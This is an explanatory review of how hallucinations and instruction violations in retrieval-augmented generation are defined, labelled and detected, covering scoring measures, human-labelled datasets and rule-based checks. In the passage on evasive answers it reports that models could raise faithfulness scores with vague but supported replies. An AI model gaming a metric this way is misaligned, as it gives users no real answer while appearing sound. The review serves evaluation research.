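# Detecting hallucination and instruction-following failures in retrieval-augmented generation

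## The two failures and how a detector is scored

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer questions from a chosen set of documents. Software searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. As Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, the method is popular because a model's knowledge is fixed by its training and leaves out a client's files or yesterday's news.

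A model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt contains the right passage. A hallucination is content in the answer that the passages contradict or do not support. An instruction violation is a failure to do something the prompt required, such as keeping to a word limit or including a citation. A detector is any procedure that flags answers with either failure.

### How a RAG system produces an answer

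Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system joined a trained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Most current systems leave the generator as it is and change only what goes into its prompt.

In the process that *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes, software prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database stores the chunks and their embeddings. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. It then re-ranks them and drops some if they will not all fit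 in the prompt. The remaining chunks are the retrieved context. The model writes the answer from a prompt that contains the operator's instructions, the retrieved context and the question. In the pipeline set out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model also supplies a citation for each claim.

Tang and colleagues describe putting the retrieved passages in the prompt as the default, but some research systems feed them into the model's inner layers or even its weights. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Putting the passages in the prompt helps detection because it leaves a text that a person or a program can compare with the answer.

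Such a comparison also checks the answer only against that text, so it can miss failures in retrieval. Barnett and colleagues studied three working systems, and one fault they found was that the search failed to return a document containing the answer because it ranked too low. If the model then replies "the documents do not cover this", its answer is unhelpful but fully consistent with the retrieved context.

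### A returns policy and four answers

Suppose an online shop uses a RAG system to answer customers' questions. A customer asks how long they have to return an order and who pays for return shipping. The system retrieves this passage from the returns policy: "Customers may return orders within 30 days. Refunds take 5 to 7 business days." In the prompt, the shop instructs the model to answer only from the passage, cite it, and say so if the answer is missing.

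The order to answer only from the source is a grounding instruction. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) prints several similar instructions from its test set, including "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Another also requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, so one prompt can combine rules about content and form.

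Here are four possible replies to the customer.

| Name | Answer | Hallucination? | Instruction violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | "You have 30 days to return an order (Returns policy). The policy does not cover who pays for return shipping." | No | No |
| Free-shipping answer | "You have 30 days to return an order, and return shipping is free (Returns policy)." | Yes, unsupported | Yes, it goes beyond the source and never admits the gap |
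| 60-day answer | "You have 60 days to return an order (Returns policy). The policy does not cover who pays for return shipping." | Yes, contradicted | Only of the grounding instruction |
| Uncited answer | "You have 30 days to return an order. The policy does not cover who pays for return shipping." | No | Yes, the citation is missing |

The free-shipping answer is both a hallucination and an instruction-following failure. It is a hallucination because nothing in the passage supports free return shipping. It also breaks two of the prompt's instructions, to use only the source and to say when the source has no answer. Saying so is called abstention, and the model should have abstained on the return-shipping half of the question. Without the prompt's three instructions, the claim would still be a hallucination, but it would not be an instruction-following failure.

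Strictly speaking, any hallucination breaks a grounding instruction, so the 60-day answer does too. For that answer the extra label adds little.

### Faithful and true

An answer is faithful if the retrieved context supports everything it states, whether or not it is true. If the shop does pay for returns, the free-shipping answer is true but still unfaithful. If the shop moved to 60 days last week and nobody has updated the policy page, the 60-day answer is true and the sound answer is false, but only the sound answer is faithful.

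Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend the strict reading on practical grounds in *RT4CHART*. In many businesses the documents are the authoritative record. Details such as what a subscription includes vary between plans and change over time, so a model's memory is a poor guide to them. The strict reading also lets an auditor check every claim against the documents alone.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two criteria formally. Break an answer into its separate claims and compare each with a reference text. Under the faithfulness criterion the answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support at least one claim. Under the factual-correctness criterion it is hallucinated only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. The criteria agree on a correct answer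 standing alone, on a correct answer with a false detail added, and on a wrong answer. They part over a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which only the faithfulness criterion condemns. (The factual criterion also takes the reference itself to be right, an assumption that the out-of-date policy page would break.)

They study general question sets with short reference answers, where marking a true elaboration as wrong is a labelling mistake. For most pairs of grading and answering models, the grader agreed more closely with human judgments of correctness when it was prompted to judge correctness instead of faithfulness. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target in RAG. A detector's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the labels mark correctness or faithfulness.

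Tests of truth and faithfulness can give very different results. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 18 questions to commercial RAG products three times each, after checking that the document collection did not contain the answers. Google's Gemini product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. Those 33 would pass a test of truth but fail a test of faithfulness, because the model must have drawn them from its training. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a competing product included in the comparison, but the difference between the two criteria does not depend on how the products ranked.

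### Contradicted and unsupported

Older writing calls contradicted content "intrinsic" hallucination and unsupported content "extrinsic" hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. An answer that correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic, because the added claim may well be true but is not in the source.

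Yu and colleagues label each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to flag the whole answer. Contradicted and baseless claims require different searches. To show that the 60-day answer is wrong, a detector needs only the sentence about 30 days. No sentence in the policy contradicts the claim of free shipping, so the detector has to establish that nothing in the entire retrieved context supports it, which is harder when the context runs to many pages.

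British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a real dispute of the 60-day kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Jake Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot's reply linked to the policy page that contradicted it. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, so the case is an example of the error but does not show that a RAG system made it.

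An answer can follow an instruction to cite its sources and still misstate them, as the 60-day answer does. Even an accurate citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the source, since the model may have produced the answer from its training and merely attached a source to it. Tang and colleagues note that finding out requires an experiment, such as removing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

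### Why instruction violations need their own count

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats failure to follow instructions as a type of hallucination rather than a separate failure. In its example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it isn't the translation the user asked for. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same classification.

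For detection this is an awkward grouping. A program can find a missing citation without opening the policy, whereas no one can judge "return shipping is free" without reading it. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, count the failures separately. They gave 13 model configurations 600 business queries with retrieved passages and had another language model record violations of four kinds:

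- **Scope:** the answer strays outside the assigned subject.
- **Format:** it breaks a rule on structure or length.
- **Tone:** it departs from the prescribed style.
- **Procedure:** it skips a required step, such as passing a complaint to a human.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode each hallucinated in 3% of answers, but GPT-5 committed 660 instruction violations and Gemini 1,094. These are 2025 models and one model graded the answers, but a gap that large between systems with equal hallucination rates is hard to explain if the two counts measure one underlying fault. The study's definition of a correct answer requires following every instruction, yet 88% of GPT-5's answers passed as correct despite 660 violations in 600 answers. The grader seems to have judged accuracy largely without regard to instruction-following.

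A faithful answer can fail the prompt by omitting a citation or, more basically, by not answering the question. For example, a model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document fully supports this reply, but the reply is useless because it doesn't give the reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that a model could raise its faithfulness score with such evasive answers, and they disqualify them before computing the final score.

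### Scoring a detector

Suppose people have checked 1,000 answers and found 200 of them faulty. A detector flags 250 answers, and 150 of those flags are right. That leaves 100 false alarms, 50 faulty answers it missed and 700 sound answers it did not flag.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 150 / 250 | 60% |
| Recall | Share of faulty answers that get a flag | 150 / 200 | 75% |
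| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 67% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (150 + 700) / 1,000 | 85% |

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses the same formulas for precision, recall and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 1,000 answers would have 100% recall and 20% precision. Its F1 would be 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%.

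Accuracy is misleading when most answers are sound. A detector that flags nothing gets 800 of the 1,000 verdicts right, so the 85% above is only five points better than that. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem when choosing language models to grade faithfulness. On 320 answers, about 79% of them sound, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy (80.9%), but its F1 on the unfaithful answers was 24.7%, which works out to catching 10 of 68. GPT-5 with a revised prompt had an accuracy of only 71.6% but caught 46 of the 68, with 69 false alarms. The team picked its graders by averaging F1 over the sound and the unfaithful answers, and GPT-5 was one of the two it chose. Precision and recall also depend on which class a paper counts. The published figures in this comparison refer to sound answers, so a recall of 98.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro means that it passed nearly all the sound ones.

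Precision has its own weakness because it depends on how common faults are, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) stresses. The detector above catches 75% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 12.5% of sound ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are faulty, which is closer to the 3% to 9% hallucination rates that Tripathi and colleagues recorded. The detector then raises 30 correct flags and 120 false ones. Its precision drops from 60% to 20% and its F1 from 67% to 32%, although the detector has not changed. In a test set where half the answers are faulty, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 67%. F1 scores from test sets with different fault rates are therefore not comparable.

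Scores also depend on the unit being counted. Response-level detection gives one verdict for the whole answer, while span-level detection marks the exact words at fault, which in the free-shipping answer are "return shipping is free". Span-level detection is much harder. On one set of 2,675 answers, the detector built by Yu and colleagues had an F1 of 84.5% at response level and 47.5% at span level.

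Many detectors produce a risk score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which to flag an answer. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

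Suppose a hallucination detector scores the free-shipping answer 0.8, the uncited answer 0.5, the 60-day answer 0.4 and the sound answer 0.1. The uncited answer counts as faithful here because its fault is not a hallucination. The detector correctly ranks three of the four pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer, so its AUROC is 0.75. Its one error is scoring the uncited answer above the 60-day answer. A threshold of 0.6 flags only the free-shipping answer, for 100% precision and 50% recall. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both hallucinations but also wrongly flags the uncited answer.

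AUROC compares faulty answers with sound ones pair by pair, so it does not change merely because faults are rare. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses it for that reason, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) makes it the main measure for comparing 16 detection methods. But a shop must run its detector at a single threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC can still produce as many false alarms as in the 40-fault case. According to *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a threshold of 0.5 might give 90% recall on one dataset and 60% on another, so an operator needs labelled answers from their own system to set it.

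## Collections of answers labelled by people

Calculating a detector's precision or recall requires knowing which answers are faulty. Many published figures come from a few collections of answers that people have checked against the retrieved context and labelled. The score measures how well the detector agrees with those people, so if it flags an error they missed, that counts as a false alarm.

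### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers in which annotators marked any hallucinated words. The answers came from giving 2,965 prompts to each of six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

| Task | What the prompt contained | Prompts | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | An everyday question from MS MARCO, a set of web searches, with three passages | 989 | 29.1% |
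| Data-to-text writing | Structured data and up to three reviews of a restaurant or nightlife business on Yelp | 1,033 | 68.6% |
| Summarization | A news article | 943 | 29.8% |

Only the first task resembles the shop's system. The other two involve no search, though the model still has to use only information from a given text.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Two of them marked each answer independently, and if their marks differed considerably, the answer got a third review. The pairs agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans. The annotators also sorted each span into one of four types.

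| Type | Source | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The data lists reservations as "false" | The restaurant "takes reservations" |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer had trouble finding a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is "in a crowded area" |
| Evident baseless information | The data lists takeout as available | Customers can get takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions | Stir in "cooked onions" |

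The paper's distinction between evident and subtle is loose. Another of its "subtle" examples gives the happy hour as "from 4 pm to 7 pm", when the review says only that the happy hour was amazing. Those hours are as plainly invented as the delivery service. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each hallucinated in about 14% of their answers, the Llama 2 models in 47% to 62%, and Mistral 7B in 66%. These are 2023 models, so the rates are out of date, but researchers still use the labels to test detectors.

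The rates also depended on the team's labelling choices. Some fields in the Yelp data hold "null", meaning unknown, and models often treat this as "no". The team counted this error as baseless information, and it accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's data-to-text answers. The team also counted details that may well be true but are missing from the source, as the strict reading of faithfulness requires. These make up 13.5% of all spans and carry an extra tag, so anyone who prefers to test for truth can exclude them.

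### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

Annotators can agree closely and still miss errors, because two people who overlook the same error also agree. Yu and colleagues describe RAGTruth++, a relabelling of 408 RAGTruth answers that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

The researchers then relabelled a larger set of 2,675 answers. A language model first compared each answer with its original labels and flagged 1,546 apparent mismatches. Two of the researchers reviewed every flagged answer and resolved disagreements by discussion. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the old ones and 3.1 times as many spans. In 676 of the flagged answers, the original annotators had marked nothing.

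Many of the missed errors are small. One source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the model changed it to the more familiar "John Doe". The largest group, 39% of the added spans, is generalizations that go further than the source. Another 18% are tentative statements that the model stated as facts.

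The new labels also have weaknesses. A language model chose which answers the researchers would review, so errors that such models tend to miss may still be unmarked. The team spot-checked 70 of the 1,129 answers the model did not flag and found the labels more than 98% accurate. The reviewers had also built a detector, which they later tested on these labels. Still, errors like the passenger count are hard to dispute, and RAGTruth++ supports the same conclusion.

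Missing labels make detectors look less precise than they are. Niu and colleagues found that their annotators had marked only 18.4% of the text GPT-4 Turbo flagged, and concluded that the model often flagged sound content. If the original labels contain only about a third of the faulty spans, some of those apparent false alarms were probably correct detections.

### TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+ to test detectors on longer sources. It has 3,224 answers to questions from five existing datasets, which cover trivia, web searches, Covid-19 research and reasoning over paragraphs. The answers come from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model from 2024 that the researchers could not name for legal reasons. The retrieved context averages 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering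 part. A few very long documents raise that average. The longest has 94,000 characters, but half of the contexts have fewer than about 2,800.

Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels:

- Supported: the source backs the sentence.
- Contradicted: the source conflicts with it.
- Not Mentioned: the source neither confirms nor refutes it.
- Supplementary: the sentence adds something that does not bear on the question, such as a remark that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article.

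The labels Contradicted and Not Mentioned both count as unfaithful. The guidelines do not count outside knowledge as support for an answer. One sample answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article never gives his job title, so the right label is Not Mentioned. Fair paraphrases are acceptable, as are claims that match the article but are clearly false.

Under the guidelines, annotators should also ignore wrong citation numbers and not penalize irrelevance. RAGTruth's labels do not record whether summaries keep to the word limit in their prompts. Neither collection can therefore be used to test whether a detector finds these kinds of instruction violations, and the shop's uncited answer would be labelled acceptable in both.

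The team trained 18 annotators in two rounds and measured their accuracy. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators were choosing between two labels and made mistakes independently, agreeing pairs would be right 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). With four labels the figure should be higher, because two mistaken annotators could choose different wrong labels. The shortfall suggests that annotators tended to mislabel the same sentences, and extra votes help less with shared errors.

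For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. Chen and colleagues then dropped several weak annotators, using a statistical model that estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of votes. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each answer in the other two thirds. Where three people voted independently, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, which they call fair to good.

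### From sentence labels to a verdict on the answer

Each sentence is labelled by majority vote, and the whole answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences. Contradicted is the strictest, followed by Not Mentioned. In the paper's example, a three-sentence answer correctly gives the dates of the Battle of Gettysburg and correctly calls it a turning point of the Civil War, but the middle sentence says it caused more than 50,000 casualties. The source says that casualties were the highest of the war but gives no number, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. By this rule, 1,123 of the 3,224 answers (35%) are unfaithful.

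This rule suits a business that cannot tolerate any unsupported claim, but it makes long answers easier to mislabel. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of sound sentences as unfaithful, and these errors are independent, a faultless answer of three sentences has a 14% chance of getting the wrong label, and one of ten sentences has a 40% chance. The rule also gives the same label to an answer with one unsupported detail and an answer that is entirely invented. The team says it will release the sentence labels, which can be combined in other ways.

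### How TRIVIA+ chose its answers

Labelling is expensive and most answers are sound, so the team looked for questions likely to produce errors. It gave the dataset's questions to the commercial model and compared each reply with the reference answer using ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording. It kept the questions whose replies scored below 0.1 and gave them to the other two models.

Low overlap is a crude sign of error, since a correct answer can use different words or be much longer than the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE, with a cutoff of 0.3, against human judgments of 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were actually wrong. The researchers had chosen a sample with many disputed cases, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary answers. In TRIVIA+, only 18.4% of the commercial model's answers were unfaithful, even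 after the filtering. The rates for Gemma and Mixtral were 41.2% and 42.6%, so most of the errors came from the weaker models.

The filter may also have left out an important kind of error. An answer that copies the reference but changes one number scores well above 0.1 because most of the wording is the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. To check for it, they compared answers scoring below 0.01 with those scoring between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that each detector's AUROC differed by about 0.05 or less between the groups. But both groups are below the cutoff, so the comparison cannot show how detectors would handle the answers that the filter removed.

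### Natural and prompted hallucinations

RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ contain natural hallucinations, which models produced while trying to answer properly. Asking a model to write errors on purpose is cheaper. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a source text and the right answer, and told it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. In the example they showed it, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the hallucinated one is "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and picked the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 hallucinated samples, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarization.

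These samples are labelled according to the instructions given to ChatGPT rather than by human review. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may not hallucinate when told to, and that the answers intended to be sound may contain errors.

A bigger problem is that the right and wrong answers come from different writers. In the question-answering part, the right answers come from an existing dataset, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. Its instructions allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. Some right answers are a single word, such as "Conservative", so length alone could reveal a longer wrong answer.

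A detector trained on such data can learn to recognize ChatGPT's style instead of checking whether the source supports the answer. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B separately on HaluEval, RAGTruth's questions and TRIVIA+, and its F1 scores were 99.6%, 67.1% and 66.3% respectively. When they plotted the answers using numerical representations from an NLI model, HaluEval's hallucinated answers were separate from its sound ones, while in the other two collections they were mixed together.

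Prompted errors are still hard for some detectors. In 2023, ChatGPT itself, without special training, judged only 62.6% of HaluEval's question-answering samples correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Length can be a clue to natural errors too. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple rules based on answer length rivalled much more complex detectors on ordinary model answers, and RAGTruth's longer answers contained more hallucinated spans.

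HaluEval also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled, 19.5% of them as hallucinated. The labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.811. But the responses had no retrieved context, and the labellers looked facts up with a search engine, so this part tests truth rather than faithfulness to a source. Li and colleagues selected the questions on which ChatGPT's repeated responses varied most, which probably raised the hallucination rate.

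### When a language model supplies the labels

Using a language model to label answers also saves money. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) estimates that human labels for RAGTruth's question-answering part cost about $3,000, while GPT-4o labelled the paper's own collection for $535. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer models, using labels from the language model Qwen2.5-32B. Its researchers audited 90 of the labelled examples.

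Chen and colleagues tested what such labels do to a detector's score. They scored the same detectors on TRIVIA+ against the human labels and against four altered sets:

- LLM labels: an LLM judge decides whether each answer is faithful.
- Dissenting annotator: one or more annotators' votes replace the final labels wherever they differ.
- Dissenting votes: votes that lost to the majority replace some final labels at random.
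- Random flips: some labels switch at random.

The paper puts the share of wrong labels at 15% in every set. But the LLM judge matched the human labels 74.9% of the time, so about 25% of its labels were wrong.

Three of the detectors are LLM judges. The plain judge gets only instructions, the few-shot judge also gets three examples that a judge had misclassified, and the third uses a version of the few-shot prompt that an automatic tool rewrote. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the question several more times and checks whether the original answer is consistent with the new ones. The last detector is the trained Mistral 7B. The table gives their F1 scores.

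| Labels used as truth | SelfCheckGPT | Plain judge | Few-shot judge | Rewritten-prompt judge | Trained Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.2% | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| LLM labels | 76.3% | – | 92.9% | 91.2% | 70.8% |
| Dissenting annotator | 67.8% | 68.0% | 68.2% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Dissenting votes | 64.4% | 65.1% | 63.6% | 62.2% | 61.2% |
| Random flips | 61.1% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

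The few-shot judge's F1 rises from 69.2% on human labels to 92.9% on LLM labels, although its verdicts are the same. The plain judge produced the LLM labels, so it has no score in the row. The few-shot judge is nearly the same detector, with three examples added, so it makes many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as correct. Its lead over SelfCheckGPT grows from less than two points on human labels to almost 17 on LLM labels, enough to mislead anyone choosing between them.

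Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation, because F1 also rises when more answers count as faulty. The plain judge's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 48% of the answers as hallucinated, while the human labels put the share at 35%. This helps to explain why SelfCheckGPT and the trained Mistral gained F1 on the LLM labels even though their accuracy fell slightly. The few-shot judge's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.0%, so it did agree with the LLM labels more often than with the human ones.

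Human mistakes had a smaller effect and never raised a score by more than a fraction of a point. Random flips did the most damage for four of the five detectors. Chen and colleagues suggest that people tend to mislabel borderline answers, which detectors also get wrong in both directions, whereas random flips mislabel easy answers that detectors would have judged correctly.

The researchers also trained on the altered labels and tested on the human ones, which changed scores only slightly. The trained Mistral's F1 fell from 66.3% to 64.3% with LLM labels and to between 63.1% and 63.8% with the other three sets. The scores of the two judges that use labelled examples in their prompts changed by less than two points. The paper's introduction says that realistic errors hurt detection more than random ones do, but its own results show no clear difference. With 645 test answers, gaps this small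 could be due to chance. Training the detector on LLM labels lowered its F1 by about two points, while testing on them inflated the few-shot judge's score by almost 24 points.

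## Checks written as fixed rules

A fixed rule is a check that ordinary code runs the same way each time, such as checking whether every number in an answer also appears in the retrieved context. It needs no labelled answers to train on and no second language model, and it takes very little compute. Anyone can also see why it rejected an answer. But the code compares only characters and quantities, so it can miss an answer that matches its source in both and still misstates it.

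### Five kinds of rule

The most basic rule checks that each source an answer cites was among those the system retrieved. Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, built this check into an assistant for photonics researchers. The system keeps a record of the passages it retrieved, each with an ID. When the model drafts an answer, code converts every citation to a standard ID, looks it up in the record and rejects the citation if the ID is missing. The system must also link each claim to at least one retrieved passage. If a check fails, the system tries once more or declines to answer.

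Checking citations is harder without a closed list of sources. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look up academic references in public databases, any of which may lack a genuine paper. Flagging a reference when any one database lacked it produced false alarms on 72.9% of genuine references. Flagging it only when the databases agreed that it was missing cut that to 4.9%. A rule-based tool that also looked for contradictory details caught 82% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of genuine ones. Language-model agents caught 97% to 99% of faulty references but wrongly flagged 43% to 48% of genuine ones. If 2% of references are faulty, a rate the paper describes as realistic, about one in four of the rule-based tool's flags would be correct, compared with about one in 24 of the agents' flags.

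A rule for names compares each name in the answer with a list of permitted names. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes models that wrote "Amex Blue Cash" for a credit card labeled "amex-bcp" in the source data. A literal comparison rejects this name, although a reader would probably recognize the card.

A rule for numbers has to allow for rounding. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, has language models explain alarms from industrial sensors and uses code to check each explanation. A number x written to d decimal places passes if some number a in the source satisfies

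|x − a| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d)

If the source has 7.43, an explanation may use 7.4, because the difference is 0.03 and the limit is 0.05. It may also use 7, where the limit is 0.5, but not 7.5, because the difference is 0.07 and the limit is again 0.05. The formula does not allow for rounding to tens or hundreds, so "about 2,000" fails if the source has 1,987. The formula also rejects a correct total that the model calculated, unless the total happens to match a number in the source.

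Other rules require a particular type of evidence for each type of claim. In Gupta's system, a claim that one credit card beats another must cite a record of which card is best in a spending category, and a claim that a card's annual fee is worth paying must cite a break-even calculation. Such a rule works only if the source records are labeled by type and the model labels its own claims, so it suits a structured database better than web pages.

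Rules on format and length are the most dependable because code can check them without interpreting meaning. Klymenko's code requires a reply in JSON with three text fields and an explanation of at most 80 words. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction-following, consists entirely of instructions that code can check.

### The rules applied to the returns policy

The shop's returns policy gives 30 days for returns and 5 to 7 business days for refunds. Suppose the shop applies the number rule and requires a citation to a retrieved document. The table shows what happens to the four earlier answers and a new one, "You have 5 days to return an order (Returns policy)."

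| Answer | Number rule | Citation rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 30 passes | Passes | Correctly accepted |
| Free-shipping answer | 30 passes | Passes | Hallucination missed |
| 60-day answer | 60 fails | Passes | Hallucination caught |
| Uncited answer | 30 passes | Fails | Instruction violation caught |
| 5-day answer | 5 passes | Passes | Hallucination missed |

"Return shipping is free" contains no number for the code to compare. The shop could ban the word "free" unless it appears in the policy, but that rule would catch only errors someone has predicted, and "we cover the postage" would still get through. Klymenko uses a list of phrases to catch explanations that assert a second cause, but warns that such a list can miss a paraphrase or an unusual negation.

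The 5-day answer uses a real number from the policy, but the number describes refunds. Klymenko's rules also missed this kind of error. The prompt stated the rules, and 1,296 of 1,300 explanations from four small open models passed. The other four failed only because they left out a closing bracket. Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful. Two of the 50 said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, when 40 seconds was the delay between the first trigger and the decision. Klymenko noted this error but did not rate them unfaithful, so a stricter count would be lower than 46.

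Vague explanations also pass easily. Only 14% of the smallest model's explanations included a measurement, compared with 65% of the largest model's. The smallest model's explanations mostly restated what the alarm meant, so the number rule had little to check.

One remedy is to compare the words around a number as well as the number itself. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests this on papers written by AI research agents. Code searches for the recorded result behind each number and certifies the number only if the words around it overlap enough with that entry, and more than they do with decoy entries. In the 5-day answer, "return an order" has little in common with "refunds take", so this kind of check might catch the error.

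On claims set aside for testing, the stricter rule certified only 54% of the numbers that could be traced to a result. Sentences that report several numbers often fail the rule because each number accounts for only part of the wording. Claude Opus 5.5, used as a verifier, recognized 97% of the traceable numbers, and 89% of those it accepted were right. When the rule and the model both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52. The paper recommends letting the rule certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for people to review.

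### Four rules tested together

Gupta tested four rules on explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program works out the best one to three cards for a household's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The model writes each claim as a sentence and also fills in lists of the evidence IDs, names and numbers that the claim uses. Code then applies four "gates" to the lists:

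- **Evidence:** every cited ID exists in the program's output.
- **Names:** every name is on the permitted list.
- **Numbers:** every number matches a permitted one character for character, except that 0, 1, 2 and 3 always pass.
- **Claim type:** the claim cites the type of evidence that its type requires.

The system deletes any claim that fails a gate. It can first send the error messages back to the model for a repair attempt.

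The test used 150 cases, made up of 50 invented spending profiles with three goals each. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained each case once with a "grounded" prompt and once with an "ungrounded" one. The grounded prompt contained all the evidence and the permitted names and numbers, while the ungrounded prompt had only a short summary. This gave 900 explanations in each of two settings, without repair and with one repair attempt. The table covers the grounded explanations.

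| Model | Claims rejected before repair | Claims rejected after repair | Accepted claims per explanation before repair | Accepted claims per explanation after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Repair clearly helped GPT-4o-mini. Claude's rejection rate fell slightly, but its explanations also contained fewer accepted claims, so the model was partly dropping claims instead of correcting them. Llama's small improvement in rejection rate could be due to chance. A second repair attempt, which Gupta tried only with Claude, brought no clear gain.

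A lower rejection rate does not always mean a better explanation. Before repair, GPT-4o-mini had a smaller share of its claims rejected with the ungrounded prompt (73.9%) than with the grounded one (80.3%). But with less information, it also made fewer claims that could fail, and its explanations contained an average of 1.29 accepted claims instead of 1.60.

### Why a rejected claim is not always a hallucination

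As Gupta stresses, the rejection rates above are not hallucination rates. All 841 of Claude's claims that were rejected after repair broke the claim-type rule. One also broke the number rule, and none broke the rules on evidence IDs or names. In a smaller rerun covering all three models, 138 of the 139 claims that broke the claim-type rule cited evidence, but of the wrong type. The original prompt did not specify which type of evidence each claim needed, although the error messages in the repair attempt did.

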